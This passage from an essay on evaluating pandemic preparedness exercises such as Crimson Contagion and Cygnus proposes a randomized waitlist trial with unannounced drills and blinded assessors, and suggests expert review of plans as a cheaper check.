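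Researchers could compare the 12 states that took part in Crimson Contagion with the other 38, but the 12 included New York, where the virus spread early and fast, so a simple count of deaths would make the exercise look harmful. Researchers would need a measure that depends less on when the virus arrived, such as how long a state took to complete a correct request for federal supplies.

Governments could get better evidence from the next exercise by putting a random half of the forums on a waiting list, as in the trial suggested for AI exercises. After the first half had played, but before the waiting half did, every forum would face an unannounced drill, perhaps a 7 a.m. call about an outbreak at a food factory. Assessors who didn't know which forums had played would record how long each took to assemble the right people and find a laboratory to run the tests. With 21 forums in each group,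 one drill could detect only a large effect, about 0.9 standard deviations. Several drills would help by making each forum's score more reliable.

The forums that wait should have an outside expert read their plans in the meantime. More than 950 people took part in Cygnus, but one careful reader could have found some of the problems it revealed, such as missing and outdated plans, in a week. If the reviewed forums did as well in the drills as those that had played, governments could reserve large exercises for problems that don't show up on paper, such as two agencies each waiting for the other to act.
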